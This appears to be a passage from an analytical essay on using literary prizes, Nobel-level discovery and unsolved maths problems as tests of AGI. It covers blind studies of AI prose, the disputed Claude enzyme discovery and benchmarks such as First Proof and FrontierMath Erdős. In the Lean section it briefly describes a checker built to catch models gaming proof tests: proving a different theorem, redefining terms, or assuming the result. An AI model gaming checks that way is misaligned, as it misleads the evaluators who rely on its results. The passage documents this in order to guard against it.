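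A reader of Marcus and Brundage's announcement suggested giving judges books they had never read and asking which ones an AI had written. The AI would pass if the judges grouped its book with the prize winners. This tests whether the book seems human, which isn't quite the same as whether it is good. A judge might spot the AI's novel and still think it the best. A better test would ask the judges to rank the books, and would use manuscripts due for publication later that year so that nobody could recognise a famous one.

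### What the rules say about AI

An AI's screenplay can't win an Oscar, however good it is, so "Oscar-calibre" can only refer to quality. The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences' *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 99th Oscars* (2026), issued in May 2026, states that screenplays "must be human-authored to be eligible". The Academy can also ask filmmakers for more information about how they used AI, but the rules don't ban AI from film-making altogether, as Binns and Thomas (2026) point out in *Most mainstream films already use AI*.

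The Pulitzer Prizes' *Books Submission FAQ, Guidelines and Requirements* for books published in 2026 is more permissive and does not ban AI-written text. The book must exist in a bound edition from a US-based press, though self-published books qualify. The author must be a US citizen or long-term resident, so an AI's novel would have to be entered with a person as its author.

That person would also have to say how the book was written. Journalists have had to disclose their use of AI since 2024, and The Decoder's *This year's Pulitzer Prizes saw a record number of winners disclose AI* reports that the requirement will extend to books starting with the 2027 prizes. The Pulitzer Prizes' *2027 Pulitzer Prize Contest Open to Music Entries* (2026) asks entrants whether they used AI tools and how the tools contributed to the finished work. A board with no set criteria could easily reject a novel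 solely because its entrant disclosed that AI wrote it.

Other prizes have excluded books for reasons unrelated to the writing. The organisers of New Zealand's national book awards rejected two novels by well-known authors because AI had generated the covers, according to Qazinform's *AI covers push two authors out of top literary prize*.

### Blind comparisons of short passages

The most careful test of literary quality so far used passages of no more than 450 words. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) recruited 28 writers from leading American MFA programmes in creative writing. Each wrote passages in the style of acclaimed authors such as Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Marilynne Robinson. The writers received 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of what should happen in the passage.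 They earned $75 per passage and had no time limit.

AI models did the same task in two ways. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro first worked from the same instructions as the writers. The researchers then fine-tuned (further trained) a separate copy of GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors, using the author's complete works except the passages that the human writers had imitated. The median cost was $81 per author.

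The 28 writers also served as expert judges, but never judged their own work. The other judges were 516 college-educated general readers. Each judge saw a human passage and an AI passage without being told which was which, and chose the better written one or the one closer to the author's style. The table shows how often they chose the AI passage.

| AI system | Judges | Better written | Closer in style |
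|---|---|---|---|
| Given instructions only | MFA writers | 27% | 29% |
| Given instructions only | General readers | 57% | 51% |
| Fine-tuned on the author | MFA writers | 58% | 74% |
| Fine-tuned on the author | General readers | 70% | 80% |

Chakrabarty and colleagues mostly report these results as odds ratios, and the percentages in the first two rows are derived from those ratios. An odds ratio makes the preferences look bigger than they are because it divides the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one. For example, the general readers' ratio of 5.42 for fine-tuned writing means they chose the AI passage 70% of the time. The experts' preference on quality was small, with a margin of error from 52% to 63%.

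Experts and general readers disagreed sharply before the AI was fine-tuned and much less afterwards. The experts were apparently reacting in part to chatbot habits such as clichés. The more confidently a detection program classified a passage as AI-written, the less often the experts chose it. Fine-tuning removed most of these habits, and the program detected only 3% of the fine-tuned passages, compared with 97% of the earlier AI passages.

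This is strong evidence that an AI can write an accomplished half-page. It is much weaker evidence about prize-level books, partly because the passages were so short. The AI also competed with talented writers imitating Han Kang, not Han Kang herself. The researchers supplied the events of each passage, so neither side had to decide what should happen or why a reader should care. The experts were judging passages by fellow participants, who were writing outside their own styles. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), a related study with 131 general readers, again used 28 MFA writers as both authors and judges, so it lacks the separate panel of critics that would make the result more convincing.

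### Longer texts

A 300-page novel has roughly 90,000 words, 200 times as many as the longest passage in the 2025 study. Nobody appears to have published a blind comparison of whole books written by people and by AI, though researchers have begun to test longer pieces.

In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), human judges scored complete short stories by humans and AI on 11 qualities without knowing who wrote them. The scores for the two groups differed significantly on only authenticity and elaboration, and the AI stories scored higher on both. An AI judge, which also didn't know who wrote the stories, gave the two groups significantly different scores on all 11 qualities and strongly favoured the AI stories. A contest for AI novels therefore can't cut costs by using AI judges.

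*StoryScope* (2026) suggests that AI fiction differs from human fiction in more than style. It compared human fiction with 51,336 AI stories and could still tell them apart by their narrative choices after removing stylistic cues. A story can be recognisably AI-written without being bad. But the fine-tuning in the 2025 study used excerpts of 250 to 650 words, which teach a model how an author's sentences sound and very little about how she builds a plot.

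The longest texts in these experiments were translations. In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026), 15 avid readers compared published human translations of book excerpts, about 8,000 words each, with versions by an AI system. They preferred the human translations. The original author had already done all the planning, so the AI only had to sustain good prose. However, the AI systems and the task differed from those in the other experiments, so length may not be why the AI translations did worse.

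The translation study cost $4,000 and paid its readers $27.50 an hour. At 250 words a minute, a 90,000-word novel takes six hours to read, so 30 people could each read one human novel and one AI novel for about $9,900 at the same rate. Professional critics would charge more, but the cost would still be far less than the $1 million of computing that Marcus and Brundage allow for each task.

### Prizes and AI text in 2026

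For a while, the Commonwealth Short Story Prize looked like an accidental blind test of AI writing. The Free Press' *Did AI Write This Prizewinning Story?* (2026) describes how readers and judges cut 7,806 entries to 200, then 25, then five regional winners. One winner was "The Serpent in the Grove" by Jamir Nazir of Trinidad, whose prose a judge called "precise yet richly evocative". After the magazine Granta published it, a professor who studies AI ran it through Pangram, a detection program, which labelled it entirely AI-generated. Nazir denied using AI. According to Rowe's *Literary prize winner accused of using AI in award-winning story*, Granta concluded that the story was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human".

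Prospect's *Literary prizes are for writers, not machines* reports that the Commonwealth Foundation investigated, said it was satisfied that Nazir had not used AI, and named him the overall winner. If that finding is right, the case is no evidence that AI can win a literary prize, though it does bear on how reliable AI detectors are. The Week's *AI row casts a shadow over literary prize* notes that Pangram claims 99% accuracy. If that means it wrongly flags 1% of human stories, it would flag about 78 honest writers in a contest of this size. The fine-tuned passages show that Pangram can also miss nearly all the AI text from a system trained to write like a particular author.

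A dispute over the Haitian-Canadian novelist Thélyson Orélien is no clearer. He won the Prix du roman Fnac, a French prize, and on the same day faced accusations that AI had written the book. His Canadian publisher cut ties with him, and The Indian Express' *When AI vies for literary glory* (2026) reports that the novel also lost its place on the longlist for the Prix Goncourt, France's highest literary award. Orélien says he used AI for research but not for writing.

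Prize winners who have disclosed their use of AI mostly used it for tasks other than writing. The Decoder counts a record eight Pulitzer winners and finalists in journalism who disclosed using AI in 2026. The Wall Street Journal used a model to summarise thousands of public documents about floods in Texas, and the Minnesota Star Tribune used ChatGPT to translate a diary, then asked language experts to check the result. The Nobel-winning novelist Olga Tokarczuk has said that language models are part of her creative process, which could mean anything from looking up facts to drafting scenes.

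A new French award, the Prix Pascal de Littérature IA, may produce better evidence because entrants must submit their prompts and explain how they worked. Judges can see whether someone typed a single request or spent a year choosing and revising. But the prize is only for fiction written with AI, so winning it won't show how a book compares with the best books written by humans.

### What a prize-level book would show

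People who take this threshold seriously argue that writing a fine novel requires several abilities at once. The writer has to plan across hundreds of pages, keep track of what each character knows and wants, and find something new to say. An AI that managed all this could probably do other long and difficult work.

A short story that fools a panel of judges is only weak evidence for this argument. Writing one doesn't require a long plan, and a weak system can succeed if someone picks the best of many attempts, as with the ten images per prompt in Scott Alexander's bet. Recognising the best story takes taste, which may come from the person rather than the system.

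A good 300-page book is much harder to produce by luck than a good short piece. Suppose a book has 30 chapters, and each has a 95% chance of avoiding a mistake that ruins the book, such as a character forgetting her own secret. If the mistakes are independent, the book has only a 21% chance of avoiding them all. At 99% per chapter, that chance rises to 74%. An AI can reread its draft and fix mistakes, but finding a contradiction between chapters 3 and 26 is part of the ability being tested.

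Sceptics may reply that literary taste is noisy and easy to exploit, so even a prize-worthy book would be weak evidence of how well an AI does other work. There is some support for this in the 2025 study, whose general readers barely agreed about quality. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.08 before fine-tuning and 0.12 after it. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) also questions whether averaging readers' ratings gives an objective measure of quality, because different groups of readers value different features.

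But the MFA writers agreed much more, at 0.41 before fine-tuning and 0.67 after it, so trained taste is evidently not just noise. It may still be easy to imitate, since the $81 models did so for half a page, but no one has shown that the same method works for a plot.

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate how much each result should count. A forecaster starts with a 10% probability that an AI can plan and complete long intellectual work in many fields.

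| Result | Chance if the hypothesis is true | Chance if it is false | Likelihood ratio | New forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short story fools the judges | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 14% |
| Short story doesn't | 10% | 40% | 0.25 | 3% |
| Book is as good as prize winners | 50% | 5% | 10 | 53% |
| Book isn't | 50% | 95% | 0.53 | 6% |

The book has the larger ratio because there are fewer ways to write it without the broad ability. Noisy judges would lower that ratio. If the panel also passed one in five of the books that weren't good enough, the chances of a pass would rise to 60% and 24%, and the ratio would fall from 10 to 2.5. So the sceptics' point about taste is a good reason to use a large panel of experts, but it doesn't make the test worthless.

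A coherent novel would count for much less than one that is also of prize-level quality. *StoryScope* cites a sample of 14,000 self-published novels on Amazon, nearly 20% of which the detector Pangram flagged as largely AI-generated. Detectors make mistakes, and nobody knows how heavily people edited these books. Still, some of the flagged books are presumably coherent from beginning to end, so few people would be surprised if a machine produced another.

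Others object that failure is also weak evidence, because hardly any capable person could write such a book. As with Marcus and Brundage's list, that depends on whether AGI has to match a typical adult or the best people. By the typical-adult standard, the chance of a prize-level book might be 2% with AGI and 0.5% without it. A failure would then lower a 10% forecast only to 9.9%, while a success would raise it to 31%. By the stricter standard, an AI that can't write the book under fair conditions isn't AGI. The table also shows that failing at the short story should lower a forecast more than failing at the book, because a capable system would probably manage the story.

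The reason jurors reject an AI's novel also matters. Dull prose is weak evidence about whether the AI could run a long research project, since people who can't write a great novel can usually still remember which characters have died. But if the AI forgets that a character has died and later brings them back, the same weakness would probably spoil its research too.

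## Nobel-level discovery as a threshold

The discovery task on Marcus and Brundage's list differs from the book and screenplay tasks because an AI system has already contributed to prize-winning work. In October 2024 the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gave half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind. They had led the development of AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the order of its chemical building blocks. Biologists had wanted a way to do this for about 50 years, but AlphaFold can't hold a conversation or read a scientific paper.

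### AlphaFold and the people who won

Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* mentions in passing that AlphaFold "won" the Nobel Prize, a common mistake. In practice, the science committees award the prize only to individual people, at most three at a time. An AI system would not receive it even if its work were as good as any laureate's, so "Nobel-calibre" can only describe the quality of the work.

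People also did much of the work around AlphaFold. Hassabis and his colleagues decided that protein shapes were worth years of effort, and they designed the system. It learned from shapes that laboratories had spent decades measuring, and Scripps News attributes AlphaFold's strength to this narrow, specialised data. AlphaFold then made predictions that no person could make, and the organisers of a blind contest compared them with shapes that laboratories had measured but not yet published.

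We can infer a lot about a human scientist from a prize-winning discovery, as we can from an Olympiad medal, because the scientist has usually also learned a field, chosen a problem and recognised a good answer. With AlphaFold, people supplied those other abilities. Anyone who had regarded an AI's part in Nobel-winning work as a sufficient condition for AGI was wrong, because AlphaFold played such a part without being AGI. Hassabis himself thinks today's AI is still far from AGI, according to heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO*.

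### Four stricter versions

In 2016 the systems biologist Hiroaki Kitano proposed what he later called the Nobel Turing Challenge, which is to build, by 2050, a highly autonomous system that does science as well as the best human scientists and makes some discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. The system would have to find and test its own hypotheses, which AlphaFold did not do. Kitano expected it to explore enormous numbers of hypotheses, whereas human scientists have to commit their careers to a few good questions. The challenge is a goal for a research programme and has no test to run, so the system would have to be judged on the body of work it produces.

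Hassabis's standard is originality. According to heise online, he thinks a system should come up with groundbreaking conjectures of its own, and that solving an equation or proving a conjecture isn't enough. The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* gives his most precise version of the test, from February 2026. A system would be trained only on what people knew up to 1911, then tested on whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Hassabis said that if it could, "that would be AGI."

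Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI" to AGI. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, mathematics, engineering and writing, and that could work alone on an assigned task for days or weeks. This definition requires breadth, which the other versions don't, but the system doesn't have to discover anything or choose its own problems. Testing for such a system would also require an operational definition of "smarter than".

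Marcus and Brundage ask for "paradigm-shifting", Nobel-calibre discoveries made with "little or no human involvement", but they don't say whether a person may choose the field or carry out the experiments. Yuval Elani, a biochemical engineer at Imperial College London quoted by Scripps News, says robots aren't close to doing the fiddly one-off jobs that a good student does in a laboratory. If a person's laboratory work counts as human involvement, the discovery task makes the bet depend on robotics after all, at least for most of biology and chemistry.

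| Version | Autonomy | Choice of problem | Novelty | Breadth | Can anyone run it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitano | high | by the system | new to science | one field could be enough | no, only judge results by 2050 |
| Hassabis | high | depends on the prompt | new to the system only | one theory | yes, in principle |
| Amodei | weeks of unsupervised work | not required | not required | most fields | not as worded |
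| Marcus and Brundage | "little or no human involvement" | not stated | new and paradigm-shifting | not required for this task | a panel judges at the end of 2027 |

### Rediscovering general relativity

Hassabis's test has a known answer, which is rare for a test of original thought, so physicists can check whether a system has written down Einstein's equations. The importance of relativity is also clear without a prize. Einstein never received a Nobel Prize for it, and the committee honoured him mainly for explaining the photoelectric effect.

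A 1911 training cutoff makes the general relativity test easier than it sounds. In 1907 Einstein published the idea behind the theory, that gravity and acceleration have equivalent effects, and in 1911 he used it to argue that the sun's gravity bends starlight. A system trained on everything up to that year would therefore start with his statement of the problem, a partial answer, and the mathematics he needed, which had been in print since 1900. With a 1904 cutoff, the system would also have to find the problem.

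Training such a system is difficult because people had written much less by 1911, and archives have digitised only part of it. In December 2025 a group at the University of Zurich described Ranke-4B, a family of language models trained only on text up to dates such as 1913. Each learned from about 80 billion tokens (words and parts of words). Meta trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion, nearly 200 times as many. The Zurich group wanted to study how people of the period wrote and thought, not to rediscover physics. If a model like this failed to find general relativity, the shortage of text would be enough to explain the failure, so we would learn very little about modern methods.

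A success could also be misleading if later knowledge got into the model's training data or prompt. A scanned book from 1905 may include a preface from 1950. Researchers also have to train the model to answer questions, using example conversations written by people or AI systems that know about relativity. Even the prompt can include part of the answer, since a physicist who asks for a theory of gravity based on curved space has already done much of Einstein's work.

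Examiners could unintentionally help the system if they accept many attempts. A system with a 1% chance of writing the right equations on each attempt has a 95% chance of writing them at least once in 300 attempts, and physicists who know the answer would immediately spot them. Einstein had to recognise the right theory himself, partly by showing that it explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit. A fair test would make the system submit one theory and its reasons for preferring it.

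Nobody appears to have published a successful run of this test, but researchers have tried easier versions. In 2019 Vahe Tshitoyan and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory trained a simple language model on summaries of materials-science papers published before a chosen year. They then took compounds that nobody had studied as thermoelectrics, which convert heat into electricity, and ranked them by how closely the model associated them with that property. Within five years, scientists had studied the top 50 as thermoelectrics about eight times as often as compounds picked at random. So old papers contain usable clues to later discoveries. But people chose the property to look for, and ranking known compounds is far from inventing a theory.

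Something similar happened by accident in 2025, when Google asked its AI co-scientist how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. The microbiologist José Penadés had already answered this question but not published the result. The system suggested his team's answer, that the pieces of DNA pick up tails from different viruses. Penadés emailed Google to ask whether it had access to his computer. However, the system had received a 2023 paper in which his team described these pieces of DNA stealing viral tails to spread. It still had to infer that the tails came from different viruses, but that was a short step. Hassabis's test has the same weakness if the examiners select the old papers, because a small, well-chosen collection points towards the answer.

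### The enzyme claim of September 2026

On September 23, 2026, Anthropic made the best-known recent claim of an AI discovery outside mathematics. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) states that the company's Claude models found the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a tool for editing genes.

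Anthropic's biologists asked for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 AI agents searched a huge database for 21 hours. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, the agents found more than 200,000 genes for this type of enzyme and picked out 20 for a closer look. One agent noticed a row of repeated DNA sequences in viruses that infect bacteria. The repeats were beside an unusual reverse transcriptase and a second gene of unknown function. The agent counted the repeats, searched the scientific literature and filed a report. Anthropic's scientists carried out the laboratory experiments.

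Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues present the details in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, a preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed. They point out that ordinary database search software sorts sequences by features specified in advance, so it misses any other kind of oddity. Claude found the repeats by reading the DNA directly, unlike AlphaFold, which predicted only what its designers had built it to predict.

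The enzyme was already known. Infobae's *Una IA encontró algo nuevo dentro de un virus* (2026) traces it to a September 2021 paper about a virus found on pig farms. That paper identified the enzyme and proposed an associated RNA, but did not describe the repeats or the second gene. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, Anthropic claims only the discovery of the wider system. The system's function is still unknown.

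Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says his group had already made the discovery attributed to Anthropic's AI. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that the group had been sharing its research with Claude. According to his timeline in The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, he first found the enzymes in 2022. More than a year ago, his group identified the RNA molecules that go with them, using the same data from a 2022 experiment that Anthropic says its AI located by itself. He had worked with Claude for three years and uploaded drafts of his dissertation and manuscripts about the enzymes.

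Mestre told CNN, in a report carried by Scripps News, that he can't show Anthropic took his work. He thinks either his material somehow got into the training data or, more plausibly, people knew more and steered the search more than "autonomous discovery" suggests. According to The Insider, Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biology team could not see those conversations. Both sides may be telling the truth, because Mestre's work was unpublished.

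Some evidence suggests that Claude could have noticed the repeats without seeing Mestre's drafts. Anthropic gave seven of its models the same DNA and asked for a description. When the sequence was in the prompt, the four most capable models found the repeats in at least 90% of attempts, Infobae reports. When the models got the DNA as files and had analysis tools, one of them found the repeats only 32% of the time, often because it never read a long enough stretch. In the same week, a team with members from Stanford also described a comparable but distinct system, using a model trained only on DNA. So the repeats were fairly easy to find for any model that read the relevant part of the sequence.

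Anthropic's scientists chose the enzyme family that the agents searched, and the lead author, Peter Yoon, had worked in the laboratory of Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, told CNN, in a report that Scripps News carried, that experts at the top of their field had guided the agents. He thinks AI is good at finding needles in haystacks and less good at imaginative breakthroughs. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London gives the agents more credit because they had to judge for themselves what was interesting. Running the same broad prompt on a dozen other enzyme families, and publishing every result, would show how much the discovery depended on the choice of family.

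Even setting aside Mestre's complaint, the finding is far from Nobel level. Amodei told the UN Security Council that it was preliminary but might lead to a new way of editing genes. According to Infobae, he also wrote that it was at least work he would have been proud of as a doctoral student. That reasonable description sets a much lower standard than the one in his essay.

### Who chose the question and who checked the answer

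Other recent results follow a similar pattern. Clinical Laboratory International describes Robin, a system from the research organisation FutureHouse that appeared in *Nature* in May 2026. Robin searched the literature on the eye disease macular degeneration, interpreted laboratory results and proposed further experiments. R&D World reported in February 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-5 designed experiments for a robotic laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks and cut the cost of producing a protein by 40%. In Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, Claude designed proteins to attach to 15 targets. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* notes that Anthropic reports success on 14 and that two outside laboratories did the testing.

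| Result | Who chose the question | What the AI did | Who checked the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | FutureHouse | proposed treatments and experiments, analysed data | FutureHouse's experiments, *Nature*'s reviewers |
| Protein production | OpenAI and Ginkgo | designed and revised experiments | Ginkgo's robotic laboratory |
| Protein design | Anthropic | designed the proteins | two outside laboratories |
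| Enzyme system | Anthropic chose the enzyme family, the agents chose the leads | noticed the repeats and investigated them | Anthropic's scientists |

People chose the broad question in every case. The enzyme search left the most to the AI but had the least independent checking, which weakens the case for counting it as an autonomous discovery.

Checking matters because a wrong prediction in biology can look as impressive as a right one. *Deep learning gets the glory, deep fact checking gets ignored* (Thomas, 2025) describes researchers who trained a model on 22 million enzymes and used it to predict the functions of 450 unknown ones. Their paper appeared in a respected journal and was viewed 22,000 times. Other scientists later found that the predictions were full of errors, but their painstaking work received far less attention. A panel voting on a bet soon after publication might well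 have counted the paper as a success.

*ASI-BENCH* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured how much AI systems depend on human direction, using 60 research projects in 11 scientific fields, each given with different amounts of help. The average score of 18 systems was 50.9 out of 100 with a full procedure, 29.1 with only the name of the method, and 26.6 with only the goal and the data. Scores fell far more when systems had to turn a method into working steps than when they also had to choose the method. The best system, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest setting, fell from 71.8 to 51.6. Even the hardest condition supplied the research goal, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a system can find a question worth asking.

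Systems have also struggled to finish whole projects alone. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to have AI agents produce a machine-learning paper from start to finish. Three failed while the agents were carrying out or evaluating the research. The fourth produced a paper that was accepted at a conference that required an AI as first author. The attempts used models that are now old, so the failure rate is weak evidence about systems in late 2026.

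Claims outside mathematics are still scarce. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists the most striking recent achievements of AI systems. Most are in mathematics and software, where a computer can check much of the work. Only one is in natural science, a search for new medical uses of existing drugs.

### Decades between a discovery and its prize

AlphaFold's makers won their Nobel Prize about four years after its decisive result in the 2020 contest, which is unusually fast. Peter Higgs waited 49 years for his, and Peyton Rous, who found in 1911 that a virus can cause cancer in chickens, waited until 1966. Nobel committees are slow partly because they want to see whether a discovery holds up and what it leads to.

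Even if the comparison between Anthropic's enzyme system and CRISPR is right, it may take decades to learn whether Claude's finding mattered, and the Nobel Prize could go to somebody else. The finding corresponds to the step in 1987, when Japanese researchers noticed the odd repeats in bacterial DNA. Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier turned CRISPR into a gene-editing tool in 2012 and received the prize in 2020. The Japanese researchers did not share it.

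A forecast that depends on an actual prize is therefore nearly useless for estimating when an AI will make a Nobel-level discovery. Suppose a worthy discovery made by an AI in 2027 has a 5% chance of leading to a prize by 2030. A forecaster who thinks there is a 30% chance that such a discovery has happened should lower that figure only to 29% if there is no prize by 2030. Kitano's deadline of 2050 has the same problem, because with a 20-year wait for the prize, the system would have to make its discovery by 2030.

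Asking whether a discovery is "Nobel-calibre" avoids waiting for a prize, but Marcus and Brundage's panel would have to guess at the end of 2027 what a committee might think in 2045. A bet could instead depend on whether, within a year or two, independent laboratories repeat the result, other groups build on it, and specialists who don't know its origin rank it above that year's best human work. These criteria would miss some great discoveries, such as Rous's, which other scientists doubted for decades. But both sides would have an answer while it could still affect their forecasts.

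### One discovery or several

Hassabis treats a single discovery as decisive if it is original enough. He argues that nobody can reach something like general relativity by pattern-matching within a field, because the theory changes what the field is about. A system that finds the problem, invents the theory and recognises that it is right has used most of the abilities that people doubt machines have. If the conditions excluded leaks and human help, it would be hard to explain the result without those abilities.

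Real discoveries rarely happen under such clean conditions, and companies choose which ones to announce. Suppose AI developers run 1,000 projects, each with a 0.2% chance of producing a prize-worthy result through luck or unnoticed human guidance. The chance of at least one such result is 86%, so "an AI has made a Nobel-level discovery" would be almost as likely without broad scientific ability as with it. Naming the fields beforehand removes most of this effect. In the table, a forecaster starts with a 10% probability that AI has broad scientific ability, and assumes a success rate in any named field of 80% with that ability and 25% without it.

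| Result by the deadline | Chance with broad ability | Chance without it | Likelihood ratio | New forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One discovery in any field | nearly 100% | 86% | 1.2 | 11% |
| One in a field named beforehand | 80% | 25% | 3.2 | 26% |
| One in each of three named fields | 51% | 1.6% | 33 | 78% |

The last row assumes the three successes are independent. If all three came from searching large databases for odd patterns, one narrow skill could explain them, and the ratio might be only slightly above 3.2. A theory in physics, a new material and an explanation of a disease would be much stronger evidence than three enzyme systems.

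Amodei's essay applies similar reasoning to people. He noted that a small number of researchers make many of the major discoveries in biology, often the same people repeatedly, and took this as a sign of skill instead of luck. By that argument, the enzyme system that Anthropic's agents found would be stronger evidence of skill if they found several others like it, and much stronger if they also succeeded in fields where Anthropic's biologists couldn't guide them.

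Repeated Nobel-level discoveries across fields can't be a requirement for AGI, since hardly any human has made them. Marie Curie is the only person to have won Nobel Prizes in two different sciences.

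## Problems that nobody has solved as tests

Researchers have started to use problems that nobody has solved as tests of AI. Most of these tests so far come from mathematics and neighbouring fields. Mathematics has thousands of precisely stated open questions, and a computer can sometimes confirm a proof in minutes, whereas a Nobel committee may take decades to decide whether a discovery mattered.

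A model can't have memorised the answer to a problem that nobody has solved, and solving one is also useful in itself. *OEIS Open* (2026), which describes a benchmark of conjectures about number sequences, says the primary reason for using open problems is that researchers want to know whether AI can advance a field, which puzzles with known answers can't show.

It is hard to be sure that a problem is open. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions" to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had only found existing papers that answered them. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, explained that "open" on the site meant only that he didn't know of a solution.

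A problem with no published solution may still need only a small change to a known method. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) cites the mathematician Terence Tao's view that contamination is a matter of degree. At one extreme, a model repeats a proof it has seen, and towards the other it combines known techniques in a new way, as many human mathematicians do in their work.

An open problem also stops being an unsolved test once someone publishes a solution. While one team was writing *AI Discovery in Combinatorics* (2026), other researchers published solutions to two of the problems in its benchmark.

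### Checking without an answer key

The easiest way to check an answer is to run a program. This works when a problem asks for an object that is hard to find but easy to test. One of Erdős's oldest questions concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection of members has a different total. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} has this property, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest member is smaller. A program can confirm this instantly by adding up all 16 selections from each set. But Erdős wanted to know whether the largest member of a set of *n* numbers with this property is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. No finite list of examples can settle that, so a solver has to supply a proof.

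Two benchmarks use programs to check answers. HorizonMath, described in *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026), has over 100 problems, most of them unsolved. Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems has 50, each with its own program. Adamczewski and Bloom list the drawbacks of this format. Most open problems don't fit it because they call for a general proof. HorizonMath accepts some formulas because they match a known number to many decimal places, which is strong evidence but not proof. Epoch AI removed two problems in July 2026 because their programs might have missed correct solutions. It also estimates that 10–40% of its problems have no solution of the kind the program looks for, so even a perfect solver would score only 60–90%.

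Formal proofs in Lean cover many more problems. The tester writes the conjecture in Lean, and the model has to prove either the conjecture or its negation. To guard against cheating, Adamczewski and Bloom use a checker called Comparator, which rejects a submission that proves a slightly different theorem, redefines a term to make the theorem trivial, or assumes the result as an axiom.

Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what mathematicians intended. Another team ran an AI agent on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems, and the agent resolved nine. Those nine belonged to seven problems, of which Adamczewski and Bloom count only four as unambiguously solved. The answer to one of the others depended on the meaning of "density". The agent disproved the statement under one reading, proved it under a second and left it open under a third. Requiring a proof in Lean can also make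 a model look weaker than it is, because the model may find the right argument but run out of time formalising it.

Human referees can read any proof, including one that is hard to formalise, and judge whether it is new and understandable. But they are slow, must repeat the work for each new system, and sometimes disagree. Using other AI models as judges avoids this work. UQ, a set of 500 unanswered questions from online communities, combines model screening with checks by volunteers. *UQ* (2025) instructs the judging model to attempt its own solution first, and to reject any answer that is partial or merely says that the problem is open.

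### First Proof

In February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues released *First Proof*, a set of ten questions from their own research, and kept the answers encrypted for about a week. The problems had already been solved, but their solutions were not public when the models tried them. Choosing solved problems guarantees that a solution exists and shows roughly how hard it is to find.

In the organisers' own tests, the models produced a confident proof for every problem, but only two were correct (Howlett, 2026, *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*). A nearly identical proof of one of those two already existed. A sketch of the solution to another problem was in an archived copy of an organiser's website, but the models still couldn't complete it. OpenAI thought six of its ten attempts were probably right, though it had used feedback from human experts,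 which the rules prohibited. Mathematicians soon found possible gaps in at least one of the six.

The organisers called this first batch an experiment and tightened the rules. In the second batch, four systems attempted ten new problems, and about thirty referees graded 39 submissions without knowing which system had written them. For seven of the problems, referees considered at least one submission essentially flawless or in need of only minor revisions. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns that this result combines all four systems, so it should not be read as a 70% score for any one of them.

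The third batch of problems, in October 2026, penalised wrong answers because somebody has to spend time reading them. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil, a harness that calls several companies' models, solved nine of the ten problems for $1,888. GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven for $36. A system built on Kimi K3, a model anyone can download, solved none. Every problem had a human proof of at most 12 pages, so the results apply to research questions of moderate size. Referees judged that only four of Astra's ten solutions cited earlier work adequately.

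### Sixty-eight Erdős conjectures

FrontierMath Erdős is the best-controlled test that uses unsolved problems. Bloom had criticised people for treating his website as a benchmark, because its problems vary enormously in difficulty and many had attracted little attention. For this set he chose 68 conjectures, each of which would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a person solved it. None had a known proof in August 2026.

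Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours, no human guidance and no internet access. GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none. The run cost roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 for each problem solved, which Adamczewski and Bloom call modest for an important open problem.

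Astra also disproved Erdős's 1931 conjecture about sets whose subsets all have different sums. That attempt cost $405, over the $300 limit, because OpenAI had not yet published the model's prices and the researchers had assumed lower ones. They enforced the limit afterwards and excluded the result. They were right to follow the rule, but the exclusion shows how much a score of 2 out of 68 depends on the budget.

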